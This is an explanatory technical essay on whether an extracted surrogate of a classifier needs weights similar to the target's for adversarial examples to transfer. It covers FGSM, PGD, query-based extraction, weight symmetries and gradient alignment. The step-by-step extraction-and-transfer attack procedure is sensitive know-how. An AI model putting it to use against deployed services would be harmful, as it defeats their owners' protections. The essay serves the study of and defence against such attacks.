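# Whether a stolen copy of a model needs similar weights for adversarial examples to transfer

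## Model extraction, transfer attacks and two meanings of similarity

Many machine-learning models run on a company's servers, where customers can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot read the numbers inside the model. Model extraction means building a copy of such a model from its answers to queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists making adversarial examples as one use of model extraction. These are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that lead a model to a wrong answer. The attacker makes them on the copy, whose numbers they can read, and then sends them to the original. An example made on one model transfers if it also fools the other.

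How good does the copy have to be? That depends on what "similar" means. Two models can be similar because the numbers inside them nearly match, or because they respond to inputs in nearly the same way, and either kind of similarity can be high while the other is low. The model under attack is the target, and the model that the attacker holds is the surrogate, whether or not the attacker copied it from the target. (Papers also write "victim" or "oracle" for the target and "substitute" for the surrogate.)

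### Classifiers, weights and decision boundaries

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, for example an image written out as a list of pixel values, and returns $K$ numbers, one for each class it can name. The network first computes raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$, called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$f(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

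The label is the class with the largest score, $\arg\max_i f(x)_i$.

The model computes the logits from the input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $a$, computes $Aa + B$, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $A$ and $B$ in all the layers are the model's parameters $\theta$, which researchers in this area loosely call its weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the model gives the correct class $y$ a low score. The usual loss is $-\log f(x)_y$.

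The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two highest-scoring classes tie. An observer who receives only labels sees the output change only when an input crosses this boundary.

### Computing an adversarial example

An adversarial example $x'$ lies close to an ordinary input $x$ but on the wrong side of a decision boundary. "Close" usually means that no pixel changes by more than a fixed limit $\epsilon$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives $x'$ any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives it a specific wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand.

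*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input are enough to fool a model. If the score is $w^\top x$ with $n$ input values, moving each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect on the score grows with $n$, even though each value still changes by only $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 of the pixel range, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the score rises by about 5.9.

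In a neural network the input gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$ takes over the part that $w$ plays in the linear model. It is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Goodfellow and his co-authors turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps the direction in which each pixel should change but not how much that pixel affects the loss, so FGSM changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full $\epsilon$. The targeted version steps in the opposite direction, $x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$, to lower the loss for the chosen label $t$.

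FGSM is only as good as the gradient at $x$ is a guide to the loss a distance $\epsilon$ away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the point to the permitted neighbourhood of $x$ whenever a step leaves it. If the budget limits the change to each pixel, $\Pi$ clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) credits Kurakin and colleagues with this refinement of FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted the attack from many random points near $x$ and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

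Transfer also depends on when the attacker stops changing the input. An attacker can look for the smallest change that crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, or use the whole perturbation budget to raise the loss as far as possible. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses the second approach. A likely reason is that an example just past the surrogate's boundary fails against the target if the target's boundary is slightly further out.

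Both formulas contain $\theta$, so evaluating them directly requires the target's weights. An attack that does this is called a white-box attack. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Some search methods attack the target through these queries alone, without any gradient, but attackers more commonly compute the gradient on a different model.

### The attack in order

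Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, set out the procedure for an attacker who sees nothing but labels:

1. The attacker sends inputs to the target and records the labels. Queries may cost money, and a large number of them may give the attacker away.
2. The attacker picks an architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers, and trains a surrogate on the recorded pairs of input and label.
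3. The attacker runs FGSM, PGD or a similar attack on the surrogate, whose weights $\hat\theta$ are all known.
4. The attacker sends the resulting inputs to the target.

Step 3 does not involve the target, so whether step 4 works depends entirely on what the surrogate and the target have in common. Papernot and colleagues expected the two models to have similar decision boundaries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) initially requires even less, only that the substitute solves the same classification problem and that its parameters are known, and neither account requires the two models' weights to match.

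Demontis and colleagues assume an attacker who never queries the target before the attack, and instead trains a surrogate on data collected from the same source as the target's training data. They call this "black-box" too, whereas *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reserves "complete black box" for the case without queries. The difference affects what the evidence can show, because a surrogate trained without queries can resemble the target only as far as similar data and training make it.

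Studies also differ in what they count as a success. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples crafted on the surrogate that also fool the target. For untargeted attacks, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compare the target's answer with the true label and report the share of adversarial images it still classifies correctly, so a low number means good transfer. For targeted attacks, they report the share that receives the attacker's chosen label. Papernot and colleagues define success as a change from the target's own answer on the unmodified input. Comparing with the true label gives the same count as long as the target classified the original input correctly. If it didn't, that comparison could count an error the attack didn't cause as a success. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using only images that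 every model in their study classifies correctly.

### What an extracted copy can match

"Stealing a model" covers several aims, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues ranked by strictness in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019). Here $f$ is the target and $\hat f$ is the surrogate.

Task accuracy is the easiest. The attacker wants the surrogate to do the job well, and so maximises

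$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\big[\arg\max \hat f(x) = y\big],$$

where $D_A$ is the distribution of real inputs with their correct labels. The target does not appear in the formula at all.

Agreement, which Jagielski and colleagues call fidelity, compares the surrogate with the target and leaves the truth out of it:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D_F}\big[\arg\max \hat f(x) = \arg\max f(x)\big].$$

The general definition allows any measure of similarity between the two outputs, but the paper compares labels. The distribution $D_F$ can be chosen freely, so an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on.

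Functional equivalence requires $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. Exact extraction requires the same architecture and the same weights, $\hat\theta = \theta$. Jagielski and colleagues include it only as a strawman, because for many networks different weights compute the same function, and no set of queries can distinguish them.

When the target model makes mistakes, a copy cannot both agree with it completely and be completely accurate. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates this with points of two classes and three lines that separate them, one for the target and one for each of two copies. The target's line puts four points on the wrong side. The first copy's line is slightly different but classifies every point as the target does, including those four. The second copy's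 line classifies every point correctly, so it is more accurate than the first but disagrees with the target on four points.

The kind of copy an attacker wants depends on its purpose, which Jagielski and colleagues divide into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to use the model without paying for it, or to sell it, and has no reason to reproduce its errors. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants to use the copy for further attacks, such as making adversarial examples or trying to find out whose data the target was trained on, and for these, reproducing the target's errors may matter most.

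This second attacker should also choose a different $D_F$, because high agreement on ordinary inputs may show only that both models are good at the same task. If the target and surrogate each err on 10% of inputs, they disagree on at most 20%, so they agree on at least 80% even if the surrogate reproduces none of the target's mistakes. If each errs on 5%, they agree on at least 90%. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that high similarity on one set of inputs may only mean those inputs are easy, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences. Adversarial examples are unusual by design, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that an attacker who wants to construct them would care about agreement on perturbed data.

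### A ladder of closeness

Put together, these notions give a ladder from loose resemblance to identity.

| Rung | Condition | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Same task accuracy | Both models are right equally often | Labels from both, and the correct answers |
| Same labels on natural inputs | $\arg\max \hat f(x) = \arg\max f(x)$ for real inputs $x$ | Labels from both |
| Same labels on perturbed inputs | The same for $x+\delta$, with $\delta$ within the budget | Labels from both, and a rule for choosing $\delta$ |
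| Similar input gradients | A small angle between $\nabla_x L(\hat\theta,x,y)$ and $\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$ | As a rule, the weights of both |
| Same function | $\hat f(x)=f(x)$ for every $x$ | In principle, every possible input |
| Same weights | $\hat\theta=\theta$ | The weights of both, and a shared architecture |

Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients at the same input. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. All the rungs except the last describe behavioural closeness. Weight closeness is a small distance between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta$, and has no direct meaning for models with different architectures. Even within one architecture, a fair comparison should first undo weight changes that do not affect the function, such as reordering the neurons in a layer. This is called comparing weights up to symmetry.

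Identical weights give an identical function, and an identical function gives everything below it in the order, but not every level implies the next. Similar gradients do not guarantee equal labels, because the losses of two models can slope in the same direction at $x$ while one model's decision boundary is much nearer. Equal labels do not guarantee similar gradients either, because a label stays constant across a whole region and does not determine the slope of the loss inside it.

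What the rung of perturbed inputs measures depends on how the perturbations are chosen. With random noise, it is a modest extension of the rung below. With adversarial examples crafted on the surrogate, it measures nearly the same thing as the transfer rate, so it can't explain transfer. Klabunde and colleagues list a measure, due to Hwang and colleagues, that scores two models as more similar the more adversarial examples transfer between them. Under that measure, the finding that adversarial examples transfer well between similar models would be true by definition.

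Targeted and untargeted attacks may need different degrees of similarity between the surrogate and the target. If the surrogate labels every adversarial example in a set $t$, as the attacker intended, the target also outputs $t$ exactly when the two models agree, so the targeted transfer rate on that set equals their agreement on it. If the surrogate instead gives each example any wrong label, the target is wrong wherever the models agree, and it may also be wrong where they disagree, by giving a different wrong label. The untargeted transfer rate is therefore at least as high as the agreement and can be far higher. With two classes the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong label, but with 1,000 classes, 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. It is therefore plausible that roughly similar gradients are enough for untargeted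 transfer, while targeted transfer needs the boundary around one particular class to lie in about the same place in both models.

A single surrogate with distant weights and a high transfer rate is enough to show that adversarial examples can transfer without similar weights. Identical weights guarantee transfer, because an attack on the surrogate is then a white-box attack on the target. The open questions are how far the weights can differ before this guarantee fails, and whether raw distance is the right way to measure their similarity.

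Whether similar weights help transfer is the hardest of the three questions to test, and showing that they aren't necessary does not answer it. An experiment could compare surrogates whose weights lie at different distances from the target's, keeping the attack, the budget and the inputs fixed. But a surrogate with weights closer to the target's will often behave more like the target as well, so any gain in transfer might be due to the behaviour alone. To attribute the gain to the weights, the experiment would have to vary them while holding behaviour fixed, or at least measure both.

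## Mathematics: how weights relate to the function they compute

An attack uses the surrogate's weights only to compute outputs and input gradients. If a different set of weights gave the same outputs and gradients for every input, the attack would produce the same adversarial examples. Every ReLU network has such alternative weights, and they can be arbitrarily far from the original ones.

### Different weights, the same function

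Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron has incoming weights (1, 2) and output weight 2. The second has incoming weights (3, −1) and output weight 1. The network computes

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2) + 1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2),$$

and assigns one class if $f(x)$ exceeds some threshold and the other class if it doesn't. At the input (1, 1) the hidden neurons produce 3 and 2, so the output is $2\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 2 = 8$. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is $2\cdot(1,2) + 1\cdot(3,-1) = (5, 3)$.

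Now swap the two neurons. Also multiply the incoming weights of neuron (1, 2) by 10 and divide its output weight by 10:

$$\hat f(x) = 1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2) + 0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1 + 20x_2).$$

At (1, 1) the output is $2 + 0.2\cdot 30 = 8$ and the gradient is $(3,-1) + 0.2\cdot(10,20) = (5,3)$, as before. The output and gradient are also unchanged at every other input, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms and $\mathrm{ReLU}(10t) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$.

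As lists, the weights are (1, 2, 3, −1, 2, 1) and (3, −1, 10, 20, 1, 0.2). The distance between them is 22.5, about five times the norm of the original list. With a factor of 1,000 instead of 10, the distance would be about 2,236, and larger factors increase it without limit. FGSM and PGD take the same steps on both networks, so every adversarial example for one also fools the other, and the transfer rate is 100% at any of these distances. Transfer therefore does not require the raw weights to be close.

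A hidden layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ orderings, and each neuron also has its own free scaling factor. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) formalizes the scaling freedom using functional dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights changes the function. The example has six weights, but rescaling removes one direction per hidden neuron, which leaves four. The functional dimension varies with the weights, even within a single architecture.

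A network can also have a neuron added that never contributes to its output. If inputs cannot be negative, as with pixel values, a neuron with incoming weights (−1, −1) always produces zero, so its output weight has no effect. Jagielski and colleagues list such dead neurons, along with reordering and rescaling, among the reasons exact extraction is impossible. Queries can at best reveal which family of equivalent networks the target belongs to, and any network in that family is sufficient for crafting adversarial examples.

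### Close weights, different functions

Two models can also have weights that are close together but compute very different functions. Consider two linear classifiers that choose a class by the sign of $w^\top x$. The target has weights (0.01, −0.01) and the surrogate has (−0.01, 0.01). These weights are only 0.028 apart, but the classifiers disagree on every input except those with $x_1 = x_2$, where both scores are zero. An attack step that lowers the surrogate's score for the correct class therefore raises the target's score for that class.

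Dividing the distance by the length of the target's weight vector fixes the problem in this example. The relative distance is 2, the largest possible value for two vectors of equal length, and multiplying both vectors by 100 leaves it at 2. A distance measure for linear classifiers without a bias should behave this way, because their labels depend only on the direction of the weight vector.

Relative distance is also unreliable for networks with hidden layers. It is 5 for the two identical functions above, and it can be nearly zero for very different ones. For example, rescaling neuron (1, 2) to (1000, 2000) and setting its output weight to 0.002 leaves the function unchanged. Changing that output weight to −0.002 then moves the weights by 0.004, about two millionths of their length. At (1, 1), this change drops the output from 8 to −4 and turns the gradient from (5, 3) to (1, −5), which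 is more than a right angle.

Still, small enough changes to a network's weights have small effects. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks* (Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs, 2019) notes that the map from weights to functions is locally Lipschitz, so close weights give close outputs on any bounded set of inputs. How close the weights must be depends on the network. In the example, the hidden neuron produces 3,000 at (1, 1), so any change in its output weight is multiplied by 3,000.

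For classifiers, this gives a limited guarantee of transfer. Suppose each of the surrogate's logits is within $\eta$ of the target's on all permitted inputs. If the surrogate's logit for a wrong class exceeds its logit for the correct class by more than $2\eta$, the target also ranks that wrong class above the correct one. So close enough weights guarantee transfer for adversarial examples that the surrogate misclassifies by a large enough margin, but no single distance between weights works for all networks.

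### Aligning neurons before comparing weights

These failures all occur because equivalent networks can have their neurons in different orders and at different scales. Comparing weights up to symmetry removes these differences first. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, for example, Rolnick and Körding (2019) check how well they recovered a network's weights by scaling each neuron's weights to length 1 and allowing for reordering within each layer before computing the relative error.

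The aligned distance is right for both pairs of networks. In the worked example, neurons (1, 2) and (10, 20) both become (0.447, 0.894), and their output weights grow from 2 and 0.2 to 4.472 to compensate. The other neuron is the same in both networks, so the distance is zero after matching the order. For the pair with output weights 0.002 and −0.002, the same procedure gives 4.472 and −4.472, and the relative distance rises from two millionths to about 1.6.

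No ordering of an imperfect copy's neurons makes the distance zero, so one has to look for the ordering that makes it smallest. With one hidden layer, one can score every pair of neurons, one from each network, by how similar their weights are, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Standard algorithms for this assignment problem find that pairing without trying every ordering. Deeper networks are harder, because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the best pairing in each layer depends on the others. *Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth and colleagues, searches for such pairings between separately trained networks.

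Aligned distance is the fairest measure of weight closeness, but it ignores only the differences that alignment can undo. For example, two networks might be identical except that a dead neuron with input weights (−1, −1) has output weight 0 in one and 1,000 in the other. No reordering or positive rescaling makes those weights equal, although the networks give the same output for every image. A large aligned distance therefore reliably indicates a different function only when reordering and rescaling are the target's only symmetries.

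### When the function determines the weights

For many networks, symmetries are the only changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. If two such networks compute the same function, their weights must be equal up to symmetry. This is the best argument for the view that a perfect copy must have similar weights.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at folds, where some neuron switches on or off. In the worked example, neuron (1, 2) switches at the line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 0$, and crossing this line changes the gradient by $2\cdot(1,2) = (2,4)$. The rescaled neuron (10, 20) switches at the same line and causes the same change, $0.2\cdot(10,20) = (2,4)$. The position of the fold gives the direction of the incoming weights, up to sign, and the size of the change gives the product of incoming and output weights. The function does not determine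 how that product splits between the two, which is why a neuron can be rescaled without changing the function.

In a deeper network, neurons in the first layer produce straight folds. Folds from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones, by an amount that depends on the weight between the two neurons. Someone who knew the whole function could in principle reconstruct the network layer by layer.

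Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, turn this idea into a theorem for networks with a single output. Every hidden layer must have at least two neurons and be no wider than the layer before it, counting the inputs as the first layer. For each such architecture, they construct a particular network and prove that any "general" network of the same architecture that computes the same function on a bounded open set of inputs must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling. Almost all networks are general; the condition excludes degenerate cases such as zero weights or neurons that exactly cancel.

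The theorem guarantees that at least one such network exists for each architecture, so no further transformation preserves the function of every network with that architecture. A particular target may still have extra symmetries, however.

Rolnick and Körding prove a result more useful to an attacker, because it applies to any network that meets its conditions and does not require knowing the architecture in advance. The network must be fully connected, neighbouring flat pieces must compute different linear functions, and the folds of any two neurons joined by a weight must intersect. Apart from a measure-zero set of exceptions, the folds then determine the architecture and the weights and biases of all hidden layers, up to reordering and rescaling. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds the folds through queries.

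The condition on intersecting folds can fail. Suppose a neuron in one layer is off whenever a certain neuron in the layer before it is on. The earlier neuron then sends a signal only when the later one is off, so a slight change to the weight between them has no effect on the output, and no query can reveal the weight's value. Rolnick and Körding show that networks with such symmetries make up a set of positive measure, so random weights can produce them. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) calls them hidden symmetries and, drawing on the work on functional dimension, suggests that a wide variety of them may exist, depending on the weights.

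### Why approximate agreement is weaker

The identifiability theorems of Phuong and Lampert and of Rolnick and Körding assume exact knowledge of the function on a whole region of inputs. A surrogate trained on the target's answers meets a much weaker condition, such as giving the same label as the target on 95% of a finite test set. Even perfect agreement on labels would not determine the function, since doubling all of a classifier's logits changes its scores but none of its labels.

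Having only a finite sample of inputs is itself an obstacle to identifying a network's weights. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) lists only one earlier identifiability result for deep ReLU networks that uses a finite set of inputs. In *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, Stock and Gribonval (2021) derive conditions under which finitely many inputs identify a deep network locally, meaning that, up to symmetry, no other nearby weights give the same outputs at those inputs. Their result assumes that those outputs are known exactly, and it does not rule out an equivalent network with more distant weights.

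What if the outputs almost match everywhere? Berner and colleagues ask whether two functions that are nearly equal must have nearly equal weights once one is free to choose the best weights for one of them. This freedom covers reordering, rescaling and every hidden symmetry, so it is more generous than alignment. Their answer is no, and one of their counterexamples needs only two hidden neurons:

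$$g_k(x) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(kx_1) - k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(kx_1 - x_2/k^2\big).$$

If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the arguments of the two ReLUs differ by at most $1/k^2$, so the output is at most $1/k$ in size. With $k = 100$, the output stays within 0.01 of that of the zero network, whose weights are all zero. Between the two folds, where one neuron is on and the other is off, the gradient can still be $(k^2, 0) = (10{,}000, 0)$. A gradient that large requires the product of an incoming weight and an output weight to reach 10,000, so at least one of the two must be 100 or more in size. As $k$ grows, the output of $g_k$ approaches that of the zero network, while the distance between their weights grows without limit.

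The strip between the folds is at most a millionth wide when $k = 100$, so an attacker sending random queries would almost certainly miss it. The example is extreme, but the effect is not specific to ReLU. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that for every activation function that is Lipschitz continuous and not constant, close functions need not have close weights.

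Berner and colleagues find conditions under which two networks with similar outputs can be given similar weights, but the networks' gradients must also be similar. The result covers networks with one hidden layer and no biases. It excludes networks where two neurons' incoming weights point in the same or opposite directions, or where a neuron's incoming and output weights have unequal magnitudes. If the gradients of two such networks differ by at most $\eta$ everywhere, then some permitted set of weights that computes the second network's function lies within $4\sqrt{\eta}$ of the first network's weights. For a gradient difference of 0.0001, that distance is at most 0.04.

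This condition is hard for a trained copy to meet. If one of its folds is even slightly out of place, a neuron is on in one network and off in the other throughout a thin strip. In that strip, the two networks' gradients differ by as much as the gradient changes across the fold. High agreement therefore gives little reason to expect similar weights, even after alignment.

### Targets that are hard to copy exactly

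A functionally equivalent copy can be infeasible to extract. Jagielski and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the network's width, even if the attacker sees the logits. Some networks of width $3k$ take on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values each input can take.

Their construction starts with three ReLU neurons that look at one input value and together form a bump:

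$$T(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(x-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\Big).$$

This bump is zero outside the interval from $a$ to $b$ and positive inside it. The network scales each bump to peak at 1, adds up $k$ of them for $k$ different input values, subtracts $k-1$, and applies a final ReLU. The result can be positive only if all $k$ values lie in their intervals, which together define one small box. If each input range splits into $p$ intervals, there are $p^k$ possible boxes. A query outside the right box returns zero and rules out at most one candidate. For 8-bit pixels $p = 256$, so a network of width 9 ($k=3$) has about 16.8 million candidates and one of width 30 ($k=10$) has about $10^{24}$.

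We can infer little about transfer from this worst case. An attacker could skip the queries and use a surrogate that always returns zero, which would agree with the target on all but a fraction $p^{-k}$ of the inputs. The surrogate would be wrong only inside a box where ordinary inputs hardly ever fall. Functional equivalence is hard here because it requires matching the target inside that box too.

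Checking a finished copy can also be hard, even with access to both networks' weights. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing functional equivalence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Their proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. They compare a network that always returns zero with one that returns a nonzero value only when the selected numbers add up to the total. Each input is 1 to select a number or 0 to leave it out. For the list 3, 5, 7 and the total 12, the second network returns a nonzero value for the input (0, 1, 1), because 5 + 7 = 12. For the total 11, no selection works, so the second network also returns zero every time and the two are equivalent. A fast general test for equivalence would therefore also solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

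Two networks whose weights still differ after alignment may compute the same function, and in the worst case there is no quick way to check whether they do.

Jagielski and colleagues also cite a result from Das and co-workers on learning to copy deep networks with random weights from examples. Methods that use the data only through noisy averages, including gradient descent, need a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth to reach high agreement with the original network. This shows that some networks are hard to copy, but not that ordinary classifiers are, because trained networks are not random.

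### Model Recovery Complexity

One recent theory does use weights to predict how well an attacker can copy a model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, analyse very wide networks with the neural tangent kernel. In this theory the output of a wide network is close to a linear function of the change in its weights during training:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + (\theta - \theta_0)^\top \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x).$$

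Here $\theta_0$ denotes the weights before training, and the gradient is with respect to the weights rather than the input. Zhang and colleagues assume a very strong attacker who knows the architecture, the unlabelled training inputs and $\theta_0$, sees the full output probabilities, and can send unlimited queries.

Let $\Delta_v$ be the change in the target's weights during training and $\Delta_s$ the change in the surrogate's. In this setting $\Delta_s = P\Delta_v$, where $P$ projects onto the directions spanned by the weight gradients at the queried inputs. More queries span more directions, so the surrogate's weights approach the target's. Copying the behaviour copies the weights here only because both networks start from the same $\theta_0$, with the same neurons in the same order and at the same scale, so the result does not cover an attacker who lacks $\theta_0$.

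The measure they derive is Model Recovery Complexity (MRC),

$$r = \Delta_f^\top \Theta^{-1} \Delta_f = \Delta_v^\top P \Delta_v,$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the change in the target's outputs on the training inputs and $\Theta$ is the matrix of inner products between the weight gradients at those inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe MRC as the distance between the weight changes of the target and the surrogate, and expect a small value to mean that the target is easy to copy.

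Since $P$ is a projection, $\Delta_v^\top P\Delta_v$ equals $\|P\Delta_v\|^2$, which is the squared length of the surrogate's own weight change, not its distance to the target. The squared distance to the target is $\|\Delta_v\|^2 - \|P\Delta_v\|^2$. If $\Delta_v = (3,4)$ and the queries span only the first axis, MRC is 9 and the squared distance is 16. If they span only the second axis, MRC is 16 and the squared distance is 9, so the larger MRC belongs to the closer surrogate. MRC makes more sense as a measure of how far the copy has to move from its starting weights, and hence how much it has to learn.

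Read this way, MRC has some predictive value. The experiments cover 16 architectures and five datasets, with surrogates that use the target's architecture and training inputs. When two targets come from the same family of architectures, MRC correctly predicts which is easier to copy in 88.89% of the test pairs. When they come from different families, it is correct in only 55.38%, little better than chance, while predictions from the target's accuracy alone are correct in 89.78%. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, for example, MRC wrongly predicts that LeViT-128 is easier to copy than ResNet20. LeViT-128 has an MRC of 0.0018 and its copy reaches 71.8% agreement, while ResNet20 has an MRC of 0.0035 and its copy reaches 81.4%.

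The practical calculation also differs from the theory. Zhang and colleagues compute $\Theta$ after training instead of before, usually from 400 inputs, and raise its small eigenvalues to a minimum value so they can invert it reliably. The correlations therefore support MRC as a rule of thumb within a family more than they support the theory behind it.

For adversarial examples, the theory's more important limitation is that it covers only inputs from the ordinary data distribution. The main theorem gives an upper bound on the share of these inputs that the surrogate and target label differently, and the bound rises with MRC. The theorem does not include perturbed inputs or input gradients, and the experiments measure agreement without testing any attack on the target. A target with low MRC may be easy to copy on ordinary images, but the theorem does not establish how the copy behaves at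 a distance $\epsilon$ from them, where the adversarial examples lie.

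## Mathematics: what a surrogate must share for an attack to transfer

A perturbation crafted on the surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient, and it harms the target only if the target's loss also rises in that direction. For small perturbations, the angle between the two gradients determines how much of the attack's strength carries over.

### How much strength a transfer attack keeps

Demontis and colleagues derive this result by treating the loss as linear near the input. Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$ for the target's input gradient at $x$ and $\hat g$ for the surrogate's. For a small change $\delta$,

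$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta,x,y) + \delta^\top g.$$

Only the last term depends on $\delta$, so the attacker wants $\delta^\top g$ to be as large as possible. Suppose the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to $\epsilon$. An attacker who knows the target's weights uses the whole length in the direction of $g$:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad \delta^\top g = \epsilon\|g\|.$$

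An attacker who has only the surrogate does the same with $\hat g$, and the target's loss rises by

$$\hat\delta^\top g = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|}.$$

Dividing the second rise by the first gives

$$R = \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|\,\|g\|},$$

which is the gradient alignment. At $R = 1$ the transfer attack is as strong as a white-box attack, and at $R = 0.5$ it raises the target's loss half as much. At $R = 0$ it has no first-order effect, and a negative $R$ means that the attack makes the target's loss fall.

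The surrogate's weights affect the result only through the direction of $\hat g$, because the length of $\hat g$ cancels. Two networks that differ only by a symmetry have $R = 1$ everywhere, however far apart their weights are. The formula also applies to models with different architectures.

### A linear target

For example, suppose a linear target has weights (3, 4) and gives an input a score of 2, and the label flips when the score falls below zero. The weight vector has length 5, so a white-box attack lowers the score by 5 per unit of Euclidean perturbation and reaches the decision boundary at a length of 0.4. A transfer attack with alignment $R$ lowers the score by only $5R$ per unit, so it needs a length of $0.4/R$, which is 0.8 when $R = 0.5$ and 4 when $R = 0.1$.

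An alignment of 0.1 is far above chance in the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 by 224 colour image, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. It may also be enough for an attack to transfer. If a white-box attack needs a change far too small for anyone to see, an attacker may be able to use one ten times as large.

For linear models, the input gradient points along the weight vector, so alignment is the cosine between the two models' weights. A strong Euclidean attack therefore needs a surrogate whose weights point in a similar direction to the target's, but the magnitudes can differ. A surrogate with weights (30, 40) has an alignment of 1 with the target, even though the two weight vectors are a distance of 45 apart.

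The result changes if the budget limits each coordinate separately, as it does for FGSM. The attack then uses only the signs of $\hat g$, and its strength relative to a white-box attack is

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

A white-box attack on the target lowers the score by $3\epsilon + 4\epsilon = 7\epsilon$. A surrogate with weights (1, 0.01) has an alignment of only 0.61, but its weights have the same signs as the target's, so its attack also lowers the score by $7\epsilon$.

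Changing that surrogate to (1, −0.01) moves its weights by 0.02 and lowers its alignment from 0.61 to 0.59. But the second sign is now wrong, so the attack changes the target's score by $-3\epsilon + 4\epsilon = +\epsilon$ and makes the target more confident in the correct label. With a per-coordinate budget, the cosine is therefore only a rough guide to transfer. Transfer depends on whether the signs agree on the coordinates to which the target is most sensitive.

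### Why agreement on the data is not enough

Suppose every real input lies on the line $x_2 = 0$. The target's score is $x_1$ and the surrogate's is $x_1 + 100x_2$. The two models give identical scores on all real inputs, so their agreement is 100% and no query with those inputs can distinguish them. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100), with an alignment of 0.01.

At the input (1, 0), a Euclidean attack on the surrogate moves almost entirely along $x_2$. A perturbation of length 0.01 brings the surrogate's score to zero but lowers the target's score only from 1 to 0.9999. To flip the target's classification in this direction, the attacker would need a perturbation of length about 100, compared with 1 for a white-box attack.

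A per-coordinate attack would still transfer if the attacker used the full budget. It changes both coordinates by $\epsilon$, but only the change to $x_1$ affects the target. Any linear surrogate that classifies these data correctly must have a positive weight on $x_1$, so the attack always moves $x_1$ in the right direction. If the attacker stopped as soon as the surrogate's label flipped, at $\epsilon \approx 0.01$, the target's score would still be 0.99.

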